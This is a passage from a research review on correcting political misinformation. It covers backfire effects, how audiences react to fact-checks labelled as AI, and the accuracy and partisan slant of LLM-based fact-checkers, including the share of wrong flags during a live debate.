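The comparison may make corrections look slightly better than they are, because reading a claim twice can make it more believable, which would add to the rises in the uncorrected group. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared beliefs three weeks after a correction with the first ratings of people in the uncorrected group, who had just read the claims. Average belief was still much lower after the correction.

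Corrections backfired most often on claims with low test–retest reliability, meaning that people who saw no correction answered inconsistently from one occasion to the next. Reliability accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Corrections did not backfire more often on claims that people considered important or believed strongly, although the counterarguing theory suggests that they should.

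Unreliable measures might also explain some of the older findings. In an earlier review of 31 studies by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, although only half of the 72 measures were of this kind. Nyhan and Reifler used a single question for each issue, but they compared randomly assigned groups, so regression to the mean would have affected both groups alike. The small number of conservatives in their study is a more serious weakness.

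### Political identity and hostile corrections

Someone who still believes in backfire can fairly reply that these experiments tested conditions where it was unlikely to occur. Theories of motivated reasoning predict backfire when a correction threatens a person's political identity, the corrector seems hostile and the person knows enough to argue back. A calm paragraph in an online survey may meet none of these conditions, and one of the claims Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested was about whether Marmite contains meat. Guess and Coppock themselves speculated that evidence might drive people apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other.

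*Confronting Core Issues* reports an experiment closer to such a setting, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's position on the political issue that mattered most to them. Participants' attitudes became more extreme, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. The result suggests that developers of automated corrections should pay attention to tone, although the experiment measured attitudes rather than factual beliefs, and a fact-check shouldn't be vitriolic.

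The evidence most relevant to live correction comes from *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (Blanchar and Norris, 2024), a study of Trump's claims of election fraud. In December 2020, Blanchar and Norris showed 1,078 Americans four of his real Twitter posts. A randomly chosen half saw the posts with Twitter's tag, "This claim about election fraud is disputed". Participants rated each claim from 1 (extremely false) to 7 (extremely true).

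The tag had no significant effect on the 290 Trump voters as a whole, but among those with high political knowledge, it raised belief in the claims by an estimated 0.58 points. This result is harder to dismiss because a related study, which Blanchar and Norris cite, found a similar pattern. Correcting Sarah Palin's claim that health care reform would create "death panels" increased belief in it among her more knowledgeable supporters.

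Regression to the mean can't explain the Twitter result, because Blanchar and Norris compared randomly assigned groups. They also had four ratings from each person, which should be more reliable than a single question. But the subgroup was again small. The most knowledgeable 18% of Trump voters were only about 52 people, roughly 26 with the tag and 26 without. The estimate of 0.58 comes from a straight line fitted to all 290 Trump voters, and it narrowly misses statistical significance once the analysis allows for testing both high- and low-knowledge voters (p = 0.069). Blanchar and Norris had not predicted a backfire, and they are more confident that the tags worked less well as knowledge increased than that the tags did harm.

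Their other result fits less well with the theory that corrections backfire because people defend what they already believe. Trump voters who had doubted that fraud helped Joe Biden rated the claims 0.59 points more believable with the tag, a significant increase. The ratings of those most convinced of fraud did not change. Under the theory, the convinced voters should have reacted most strongly, though their ratings may have been too high to rise much further.

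The tag also gave no facts and no clear verdict. "Disputed" could mean that Trump's opponents disagreed with him, which any knowledgeable supporter already knew. Blanchar and Norris cite earlier research finding that the tag "rated false" reduced belief in false headlines more than "disputed" did. Republicans can also accept accurate information on this topic. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports lasting gains, and the 2022 election experiment by Carey and colleagues also improved Republicans' beliefs.

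The other main argument for backfire concerns corrections by political opponents. Reinero, Harris and colleagues ran three experiments, with 1,217 participants in total, in which people rated a false tweet before and after seeing another tweet correct it. Nieman Lab reports that corrections reduced belief on average, by between 3.7 and 9.3 points out of 100 depending on the experiment. But belief rose in about a quarter of responses, and this was 52% more likely when the correction came from the other political side. In the experiment with famous politicians such as Barack Obama and Trump, it was 93% more likely.

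Duke, one of the study's co-authors, argues in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that the conflicting research can be reconciled. Duke thinks that people usually accept corrections, but that corrections sometimes backfire with some people, and that those people's politics help predict when.

There is reason to doubt this, because about a quarter of ratings in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments rose without any correction. That figure isn't directly comparable with Reinero and colleagues' figure, because they asked for the second rating straight away and used a finer scale, which registers even small changes. But they showed everyone a correction between the two ratings, so they had no uncorrected group to show how many ratings would have risen anyway.

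Noise can also make backfire look more common after corrections from the other side, even if those corrections only work less well. Suppose a correction from a person's own side lowers everyone's belief by 6 points, one from the other side lowers it by 2, and each person's second answer also varies at random with a standard deviation of 10. Nobody's underlying belief rises, but 27% of answers rise after a correction from the person's own side and 42% after one from the other side, so apparent backfire is 53% more likely when the correction comes from the other side.

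The 93% figure is also hard to interpret because Republicans in that experiment corrected only Democrats, and vice versa. An opponent's correction therefore always targeted a politician from the participant's own party, and participants may have been defending that politician regardless of who made the correction. Even in that experiment, opponents' corrections moved participants slightly towards accuracy on average. The other two experiments separated the corrector's party from the politician's, and they also found people less receptive to opponents. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) adds evidence that a corrector with a known political leaning can still be effective.

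Some evidence for backfire concerns behaviour, not belief. Guess and Coppock mention a study in which correcting a vaccine myth made people already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a later study replicated the result. Blanchar and Norris cite an analysis of more than 430,000 tweets, which found that after official corrections of false rumours, liberals shared the rumours less and conservatives shared them more. The corrections were not randomly assigned, so other events may have caused the change. People may also share a rumour to complain about the correction. Still, a live service could in principle make supporters' beliefs more accurate and also provoke them to spread the claim.

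### Supporters listening to their own candidate

Wood and Porter's experiments show that people usually accept a correction that comes straight after their own politician's words, at least in text. In the 2016 debate-night experiment, Trump supporters who read a fact-check after the debate also usually accepted it. In the 2013 health-records experiment, immediate corrections helped hostile readers least but did not demonstrably make them less accurate. The average supporter is therefore more likely to learn a little from a correction than to believe the falsehood more strongly.

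We can only infer whether this holds while the candidate is still speaking. Supporters may feel more loyal then than they do in a survey, especially if they are watching with friends or hearing a crowd cheer. They may also see a correction from a broadcaster they dislike as an attack by the other side, and corrections from the other side were less effective in Reinero and colleagues' experiments. A candidate who attacked the fact-checkers would also give supporters a counterargument.

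The pace of a debate could also reduce backfire, because counterarguing takes effort and a viewer trying to follow the candidate's next sentence has little attention left for it. But a banner with room for only a few words may be more like Twitter's tag than the paragraph of facts in a typical experiment, although it can at least say "false" and give the correct figure. The weak results for "disputed" tags therefore deserve more attention here than their small sample would otherwise justify.

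Testing this properly would take many supporters. If their ratings of a claim have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 1,600 of the candidate's supporters watching with corrections and another 1,600 watching without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point backfire. That is about ten times as many people as in Wintersieck's whole New Jersey experiment. A streaming service could recruit enough viewers and randomly choose which claims to correct for each of them. Over several debates, this would show whether the same people repeatedly move the wrong way after corrections, which a single before-and-after rating cannot show.

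## How people react when the fact-checker is labelled as AI

People who dismiss a correction because it comes from the other party, or from a newspaper they dislike, might accept the same correction from software. Researchers test this by showing people identical corrections attributed to different sources. On average, an AI label changes a correction's effect very little, though it may help with people who distrust the news media. Partisans also tend to judge a fact-check more evenly with an AI label, though they don't necessarily believe it more.

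There are two main views of how audiences will react to an AI label. One is that people rely on the machine heuristic, the assumption that software is neutral, even if they think human fact-checkers favour one party. In that case, the label should help most with people who distrust human fact-checkers. The other view is that people distrust AI as a tool of its owner. A company trains the model and can alter its answers, so the model's verdicts could look as partisan as the company does. Reactions should then depend on who owns the AI.

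### Human fact-checkers whom people distrust

People largely respond to fact-checkers even when they distrust them, which leaves less room for an AI label to increase that response. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) tested a measure of trust in fact-checkers on 1,000 people, then combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Participants saw the posts either without labels or with warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16%. If an AI label removed all the resistance caused by distrust, it might therefore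 raise the reduction in sharing in this group from about 16% to 25% or a little more.

Even an openly partisan fact-checker can reduce belief in false headlines. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Sian Lee and colleagues told 216 participants about two invented fact-checkers. They said the "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often rated conservative politicians' statements false, and the "Red Fact-Checker" did the reverse. Participants then rated headlines from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). False headlines that suited their own politics averaged 4.24 without a warning, 2.64 with a warning from their own side's fact-checker, and 2.81 with the same warning from the other side's.

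The 0.17-point difference between the two fact-checkers was not significant, but with only about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest penalty for coming from the opposing political side. The fact-checkers were also invented, so participants had no prior opinion of them. A conservative who has spent years hearing that PolitiFact is biased might react more strongly to its name than to a blue icon. Still, the result makes it less likely that perceived bias alone makes a correction useless.

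### Republicans and posts that endorse Trump's claims

Hegemann's experiment is the label study closest to political speech, because its claims came from Donald Trump's real speeches and posts on his social network, Truth Social. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans viewed 17 posts in an imitation of Facebook. Invented users endorsed claims by Trump, which were misleading in 12 posts and true in five. Each misleading post was equally likely to have no label, a label from AI, a label from independent fact-checkers or a label from other users, which represented Community Notes. Hegemann counted reacting to a post, sharing it or commenting on it as engagement.

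The main analysis covers the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post. They engaged with 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts, and labels lowered that share by 1.8 percentage points on average. Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worse than the fact-checkers, but it did better.

| Label on a misleading post | Fall in engagement | Fall after weighting the sample to match Republicans nationally |
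|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Other users | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Independent fact-checkers | 1.0 point (not significant) | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The AI label and the fact-checkers' label differed significantly in effect, with and without the weights. The difference between the other users' label and the fact-checkers' label was not significant after weighting, and the AI and other users' labels never differed significantly. The advantage of the AI label is small in practice. If 1,000 people like those in the study saw a misleading post, about 575 would engage with it without a label, 565 with a fact-checkers' label and 552 with an AI label.

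Labels also improved discernment, at least in behaviour. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones. The gap grew to 4.4 points when labels were added, because engagement with misleading posts fell while engagement with true posts, if anything, rose slightly.

Engagement is an imperfect measure of belief. A participant might avoid sharing a labelled post for fear of looking foolish while still thinking Trump was right. Comments also count as engagement whether they applaud the post or dispute it. The study can't show whether AI labels narrow the gap between the parties, because all its participants were Republicans and the labels could work even better on Democrats.

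One robustness check, which adds the 241 people who never engaged with anything, is also puzzling. Including them should lower the unlabelled engagement rate to about 48% and make every effect smaller. In Hegemann's results, the rate falls only to 53.3% and all the effects grow. The fact-checkers' effect rises to 1.5 points and becomes significant. The ranking of the three labels stays the same, but the claim that Republicans ignore independent fact-checkers depends on which participants the analysis includes.

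The type of experiment seems to matter far more than the label. Hegemann's AI label reduced engagement by 4% of its original level, much less than the 16% fall in sharing that Martel and Rand found among people who distrusted the human fact-checkers. Hegemann's effect was probably smaller because participants could simply tap "like" in a realistic feed, and because every post supported their own party's president.

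### The opposite result in 2020

Five years earlier, AI had the worst result of any label among Republicans. Yaqub and colleagues showed about 1,500 Americans 12 headlines and asked whether they would share each article with friends. Red text below the false and satirical headlines stated who disputed them, such as "Multiple fact-checking journalists" or "Computer algorithms using AI". The table shows the change in how many of these headlines people intended to share, with figures from NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020).

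| Who disputed the headline | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking journalists | 61% fewer | 40% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Major news outlets | 36% fewer | 29% fewer | 4.5% fewer |
| A majority of Americans | 37% fewer | 17% fewer | 6.7% fewer |
| Computer algorithms using AI | 40% fewer | 16% fewer | 8.1% more |

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) suggests that the 2020 result needed re-examining because many people now use generative AI in their everyday lives. In 2020, "computer algorithms" could have reminded Republicans of the systems that social media companies used to remove posts. By 2025, many Republicans had probably found a chatbot useful for tasks such as finding a recipe or writing an email.

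Growing distrust of fact-checkers is a weaker explanation. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans already thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, yet in the 2020 study the journalists' label had the largest effect on Republicans.

But the two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to experience of AI. The earlier one included satire, and the most common reason people gave for planning to share a fake story was that it was funny, which a warning that it's untrue wouldn't change. Yaqub and colleagues also used the word "dispute", which had weak results in the research on Twitter's tags. Their 8.1% increase may also be partly noise, because if they divided participants evenly between the four labels and a comparison group, each group had about 300 people, and only some of those were Republicans.

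Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment with its original headlines and wording, which would be the simplest way to find out whether attitudes have changed. Researchers can instead check whether people who know about AI or like it respond better to the AI label than people who don't, but two studies found little sign of this.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, with a 95% confidence interval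 from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The effects with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points. Neither experience with AI tools nor political party changed these results significantly.

The messages were arguments for a policy, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. A Trump supporter watching software correct Trump has a much stronger reason to care about the source than someone reading an argument about student athletes' pay who has never thought about the issue. The confidence interval is also consistent with an AI penalty of nearly three points, more than a quarter of the message's average effect. Older participants did react about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. This could matter for televised debates, whose audiences tend to be older than social media users.

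Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested real fact-checks of politicians in three experiments with 3,978 people. They described the fact-checks as either the work of humans or AI-assisted. Some AI-assisted versions represented a system that writes its own fact-checks, like LiveFC, and others represented one that finds existing human fact-checks, like Squash. The fact-checks improved discernment even when participants knew about the AI and had no positive attitude towards it beforehand. As in most of the campaign experiments, neither kind of fact-check significantly affected how people felt about the politician or how competent they thought the politician was.

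Both results make personal experience with AI a less convincing explanation for the change since 2020. A general change in AI's reputation could still explain it, because that could affect people who rarely use AI and people who use it daily equally.

### Trust in the news may matter more than party

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw four true posts and four false ones. Depending on the user's group, the false posts carried either no warning or a warning from AI, fact-checkers, other users or the social media platform. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. The AI warning had the largest effect, but its advantage over the others was not statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

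The sources differed more clearly when Horne divided participants by their trust in news organisations. Among those with low trust, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' warning and 0.20 for other users'. AI was significantly more effective than every other source in this group, but it had no advantage among people with higher trust in the news.

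Horne measured trust in the news from −6 to 6 and trust in the four false posts, added together, from −4 to 4. The regression gives these reductions in trust in the posts:

- Fact-checkers' warning: 0.56 + 0.085 × (trust in the news)
- AI warning: 0.60 + 0.010 × (trust in the news)

| Trust in news organisations | Reduction with fact-checkers' warning | Reduction with AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest distrust (−6) | 0.05 | 0.54 |
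| Median participant (−1) | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Strongest trust (6) | 1.07 | 0.66 |

The fact-checkers' warning has almost no predicted effect on people who distrust the news most, while the AI warning works about equally well on everyone. Few participants were near either extreme of distrust, so the predictions there depend on the model's assumption that the relationship is linear. The prediction for the median participant is more reliable, and it shows a difference of only 0.11 points between the two labels on an eight-point range.

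This is the best evidence for the view that people treat machines as neutral, because the label helped the people the theory predicts it would help. Some participants gave the same reason, and one wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". But warnings appeared only on false posts, so the results don't show whether people with low trust in the news became better at telling true posts from false ones, or whether they would have accepted a wrong warning just as readily.

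Political leaning did not significantly change how well any of Horne's labels worked, but other studies disagree about its effect. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Shan, Thatcher and Wattal on 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. Thatcher thinks conservatives find humans more familiar and predictable.

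This finding by Shan and colleagues seems to contradict Hegemann, who found an advantage for AI among Republicans. Hegemann measured engagement, while Shan and colleagues asked about belief. The studies also come from different periods, as Shan and colleagues used news from 2020 and 2022. Distrust of the media could explain some of the disagreement too. Conservatives who trust the media may react quite differently to an AI label from those who don't, so the average for conservatives could depend on how many of each a study recruits.

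Sample size is probably part of the problem too. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to detect a three-point difference between two labels. Detecting a three-point difference in how two equally large parties react to those labels takes about four times as many people per label. With 370 people divided between two countries, several labels and two political groups, chance could easily make AI look better for one side only.

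### AI as a referee between the parties

Partisans usually find a fact-check more credible when it clears their own party than when it clears the other one. A neutral fact-checker ought to reduce this difference. In an experiment that the Institute for Public Relations summarises, Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a social media post with misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check. The researchers attributed the fact-check to human experts, AI, a crowd of users or human experts working with AI. The AI and crowd labels significantly reduced partisan bias in how credible people found the fact-check. The bias remained when the label named human experts, with or without AI.

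The result for experts working with AI is awkward for organisations such as Full Fact, whose editors also work with AI. If these organisations describe their process accurately, they might lose the advantage of the AI label, because viewers who distrust the editors would still know they are involved.

Politicized science shows a similar pattern. Moon and Kahlor showed people a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked one of the parties, for example by accusing it of hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. A fact-check from either human scientists or AI then refuted the post. Partisan bias was weaker with the AI label, according to *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. Participants were more likely to call the fact-check objective and balanced, even when it defended the party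 they opposed, and they put less trust in the false post that had suited them. *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) also found that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning about COVID-19 fact-checks.

Moon or Chung worked on each of these three studies, so evidence from other researchers is especially useful. In Chae and Tewksbury's experiments, Republicans in some cases thought a fact-check was less biased when they knew that AI was involved. These fact-checks improved discernment about as much as human ones did, which suggests that looking fairer doesn't automatically make a correction more persuasive.

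*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* found that 284 participants in a political fact-checking task, who had a financial incentive to do well, preferred AI to sources from the other party and, by a smaller margin, to sources from their own. They recognised that all the sources were equally competent. When the task was to sort shapes, people still preferred AI to sources from the other party but did not prefer it to sources from their own. The preference for AI over their own side therefore seems to be specific to politics, which is what we would expect if people value its neutrality.

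However, people can find a machine fair without trusting it more. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, participants thought AI journalists were less biased than human journalists but trusted the humans more. AI may gain credibility by seeming fair but lose some by seeming less expert. This would explain why AI labels reduce partisan differences in several experiments but have little effect on average.

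### Distrust of AI and of its owners

Evidence of general distrust of AI is easy to find. *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection* describes an experiment in which 2,011 Americans evaluated AI news alongside human news from sources on either political side. It concludes that automated news faces public mistrust and substantial resistance from readers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged online comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Average trust was 3.69 when the label named a human author and 2.88 when it named AI. Labels that named both fell in between. Comments without a label scored lowest, at 2.71, so the AI label did not reduce trust compared with no label. Neither study tested corrections of politicians.

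Some of this distrust is about what machines can do, regardless of who owns them. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee et al., 2026) tested human and AI fact-checkers on 291 Americans. Trust depended on two opposing mental shortcuts, the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person and the belief that it lacks human judgment. Participants thought of the second more often when the system checked claims against evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news. People may think that computers are suited to spotting patterns but that weighing evidence requires a human. This is a problem for systems such as LiveFC and Verum Signal's, which show their evidence so that people can trust the verdict.

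*How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (Chua and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea of AI as its owner's tool. In the study, 139 people in Singapore rated four health stories, then saw one of the false ones again with a warning. The warning came from "the U.S.-based AI model" for some participants and "the China-based AI model" for others. Overall, belief in the story fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale. The country named on the label made a difference of about 0.3 points, about half of which was associated with how credible participants found the fact-checker.

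People therefore don't treat all machines alike, which contradicts the simplest version of the neutral-machine view. But the difference between the countries was small compared with the fall of almost 2.8 points. Some of that fall may come from asking people to rate the same story again with an obvious warning added, since no group saw the story again without one. Health stories also give Singaporeans little partisan reason to reject the correction, and a country is only a rough substitute for an owner. A closer test, which nobody appears to have published, would attribute the same verdict on a politician to AI from companies whose leaders publicly support different parties.

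Comparisons between real products don't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the products also give different information. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Ground News, a service that labels the political leaning of news coverage. Among 1,000 participants rating headlines, ChatGPT's influence varied less with people's politics than Ground News's did. But ChatGPT rated each headline's accuracy, while Ground News rated its political leaning, so participants may have been reacting to that difference rather than to the AI. The same problem affects comparisons of chatbots configured with a political leaning, and of the Republicans and Democrats who choose between Grok and Perplexity on X.

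The existing experiments mostly use a generic label, such as "AI", which doesn't name an organization that people might distrust. On television, a live correction would appear next to a broadcaster's logo. A Republican might accept a verdict from "AI" in a survey but take the same verdict on MSNBC to be the network's opinion. To test this, researchers could show a recorded debate with identical corrections and vary both the logo and the label. If the AI label made viewers more likely to accept the corrections under a neutral logo but made no difference under a partisan one, viewers would be judging the software by the broadcaster that used it.

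## AI fact-checkers that are wrong or take a political side

A fact-checker's verdict changes beliefs a good deal, even when it is wrong, but labeling the correction as AI-generated changes its effect very little. In the main experiments, people usually trusted a true headline less after seeing a wrong verdict on it. The fact-checker's accuracy mattered much more than whether it leaned left or right. In most of this research, people could study headlines at their own pace, so mistakes would probably be harder for viewers to spot during a live debate.

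### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web and was far weaker than current models. They asked it whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. Some of the 2,159 participants saw the model's answer under every headline, while others could click to reveal it. A third group saw fact-checks written by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

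ChatGPT judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, judging three to be true and four to be false, and was unsure about the other 13. Its accuracy was about 52% if "unsure" counts as a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, uses this figure.

Discernment, the difference between the shares of true and false headlines people believed, did not improve among people who saw every answer. It was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Among people who saw the human fact-checks, it was 18 points higher than in the control group, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines.

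ChatGPT judged four of the 20 true headlines to be false. Belief in those headlines fell by 12.8 points, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these answers account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 true headlines, and clear confirmation might have persuaded people to believe them.

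These calculations are based on only six headlines, and DeVerna and colleagues had not planned to analyse the verdicts separately. The comparison with human fact-checks is even weaker, because the researchers added that group a year later and so did not randomly assign people between it and the others. The human fact-checks were also always right, and each opened by saying whether the claim was true. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of a decisive and accurate fact-checker over one that often hedged, and provides little evidence about humans and software in general.

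When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who opened an answer that correctly judged a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The answer may not have caused this difference. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many participants had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. Viewers who tap on a politician's claim to see a verdict might do so for the same reasons.

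### Chatbots that search the web

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a much better fact-checker on 705 Americans. The fact-checker used GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and searched the web while participants questioned it about each headline. Every answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, followed by a short explanation with sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

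The chatbot had a left-leaning version and a right-leaning version. The left-leaning version correctly labelled 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones, while the right-leaning version correctly labelled 85–91% and 80–86%. Both would probably do worse on a live speech, because a politician's new claim would not yet have a published fact-check. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so they could often find a published answer.

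In the first study, 412 people used both versions. In the second, 293 people chose one. The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Verdict | True headlines, both versions used | True headlines, version chosen | False headlines, both versions used | False headlines, version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
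| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A wrong verdict on a false headline was less persuasive, perhaps because some of the false headlines were hard to believe.

Because most verdicts were correct, the chatbots still did more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time and never answers "unverifiable". Based on the first study's figures, average trust in true headlines would rise by 0.65 points (0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96), and average trust in false headlines would fall by 0.60. If the chatbot were right only half the time, trust in true headlines would hardly change and trust in false ones would fall by less than 0.2 points. ChatGPT 3.5's poor record on true headlines could therefore explain much of the difference between the 2023 result and this one. He and colleagues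 also note that their headlines were more recent and that their participants could question the chatbot, while participants in the earlier experiment saw screenshots.

The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The chatbots' mistakes were also not random and may have occurred mainly on ambiguous headlines, where people are easier to sway. The 2023 experiment compared reactions to the same headlines with and without ChatGPT's answers, so it gives stronger evidence that a wrong verdict lowers belief in a true headline.

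### What people make of "unverifiable"

A cautious developer might have the software answer "unverifiable" when the evidence is thin, which would ideally leave viewers' opinions unchanged. In He and colleagues' first study, however, this verdict lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two-thirds of the drop caused by wrongly calling them false. In the second study, trust in true headlines rose by 0.19 points after the same verdict. Not all the changes after this verdict were statistically significant, and the averages for it probably come from relatively few ratings, since most verdicts were "true" or "false".

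In 2023, ChatGPT's expressions of uncertainty made people believe false headlines more, while the label "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both later studies. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often said that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened, and readers could take "possible" as mild support, whereas "unverifiable" sounds more like the headline failed a check. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, people's accuracy ratings followed the order of ChatGPT's labels, in which "unverified" came between "somewhat accurate" and "inaccurate".

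Live services will face this problem often, because politicians talk about private conversations, secret intelligence and events that happened that morning. A true claim may be impossible to verify within a minute but easy to verify the next day. If viewers read "unverifiable" as "probably false", the service will lead them to doubt some true claims even if it makes no factual errors.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

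He and colleagues gave their chatbots a political slant by limiting each version's searches to the fact-checking sites and one side's news outlets, and by instructing it to reflect that side's principles. Before using the chatbots, participants saw examples of the outlets, such as MSNBC and The Guardian for the left-leaning version and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Most participants recognised the slant.

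In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots lowered trust in false headlines about equally well whether or not participants saw them as politically close. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot was on the participant's side, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible.

The exception was true news that favoured the other side. For example, a liberal might read a true headline that is good for Republicans, and a chatbot that seems very conservative might confirm it. The liberal has reason to suspect that the chatbot is helping its own side. In the first study's regression for true headlines, each extra point of political distance between a person and the chatbot changes the gain in trust by:

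0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between the person and the headline)

Both distances run from 0 to 6. For a headline 4 points away, each extra point of distance from the chatbot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.1. A chatbot 5 points away would therefore raise trust about 0.4 points less than one that is 1 point away.

The straight line may exaggerate this difference. When He and colleagues sorted the chatbots into close, middle and distant groups, only the middle and distant groups differed significantly from each other on these headlines. A chatbot that seemed moderate was thus more convincing than one from the other side, but one from the participant's own side had no clear advantage.

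When people could choose, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, which relied on outlets such as MSNBC. Among conservatives, 64% picked the right-leaning version and more than a third picked the left-leaning one. Because the right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, letting people choose would expose conservatives to more errors, on average, than liberals.

Trust showed a sign of polarization even when the verdicts were correct. Before using the chatbots, conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After their chosen version of the chatbot labelled these headlines correctly, conservatives trusted the headlines less than liberals did. The difference was small, and trust had risen in both groups, so this was not backfire. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives may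 have discounted the answers because the chatbots cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which many conservatives distrust.

These results apply to a slanted chatbot that usually gets the facts right. They do not show that audiences would recognize slanted verdicts, and people's reactions to wrong verdicts suggest that many would not.

### How many flags would be wrong in a debate

A fact-checker that is usually right can still be wrong about a large share of the claims it flags as false. Suppose two candidates make 60 checkable claims, of which 20 are false. The software correctly flags 18 of the false claims (90%) and wrongly flags six of the 40 true ones (15%). Viewers see 24 flags, and a quarter of them are wrong.

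These rates are in the same range as those of He and colleagues' chatbots, although some of the chatbots' failures were "unverifiable" verdicts and not wrong flags. The share of mistakes grows quickly when false claims are rarer. If *p* is the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims that the software flags and *f* the share of true claims that it flags, then:

Share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

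| False claims out of 60 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 4.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 65% |

If the debate had only five false claims, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even though the software would be no worse at judging any one claim. This is hardest on honest politicians, because the fewer falsehoods a candidate tells, the more likely any flag against that candidate is a mistake.

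Developers can reduce the share of flags that are wrong more by flagging fewer true claims than by catching more false ones. With 20 false claims and 40 true ones, cutting the share of true claims flagged (*f*) from 15% to 5% leaves two wrong flags out of 20, or 10%. Catching every false claim but keeping *f* at 15% leaves six wrong flags out of 26, or 23%. Errors in transcribing or matching claims would increase *f*, since they can attach a "false" verdict to an accurate claim.

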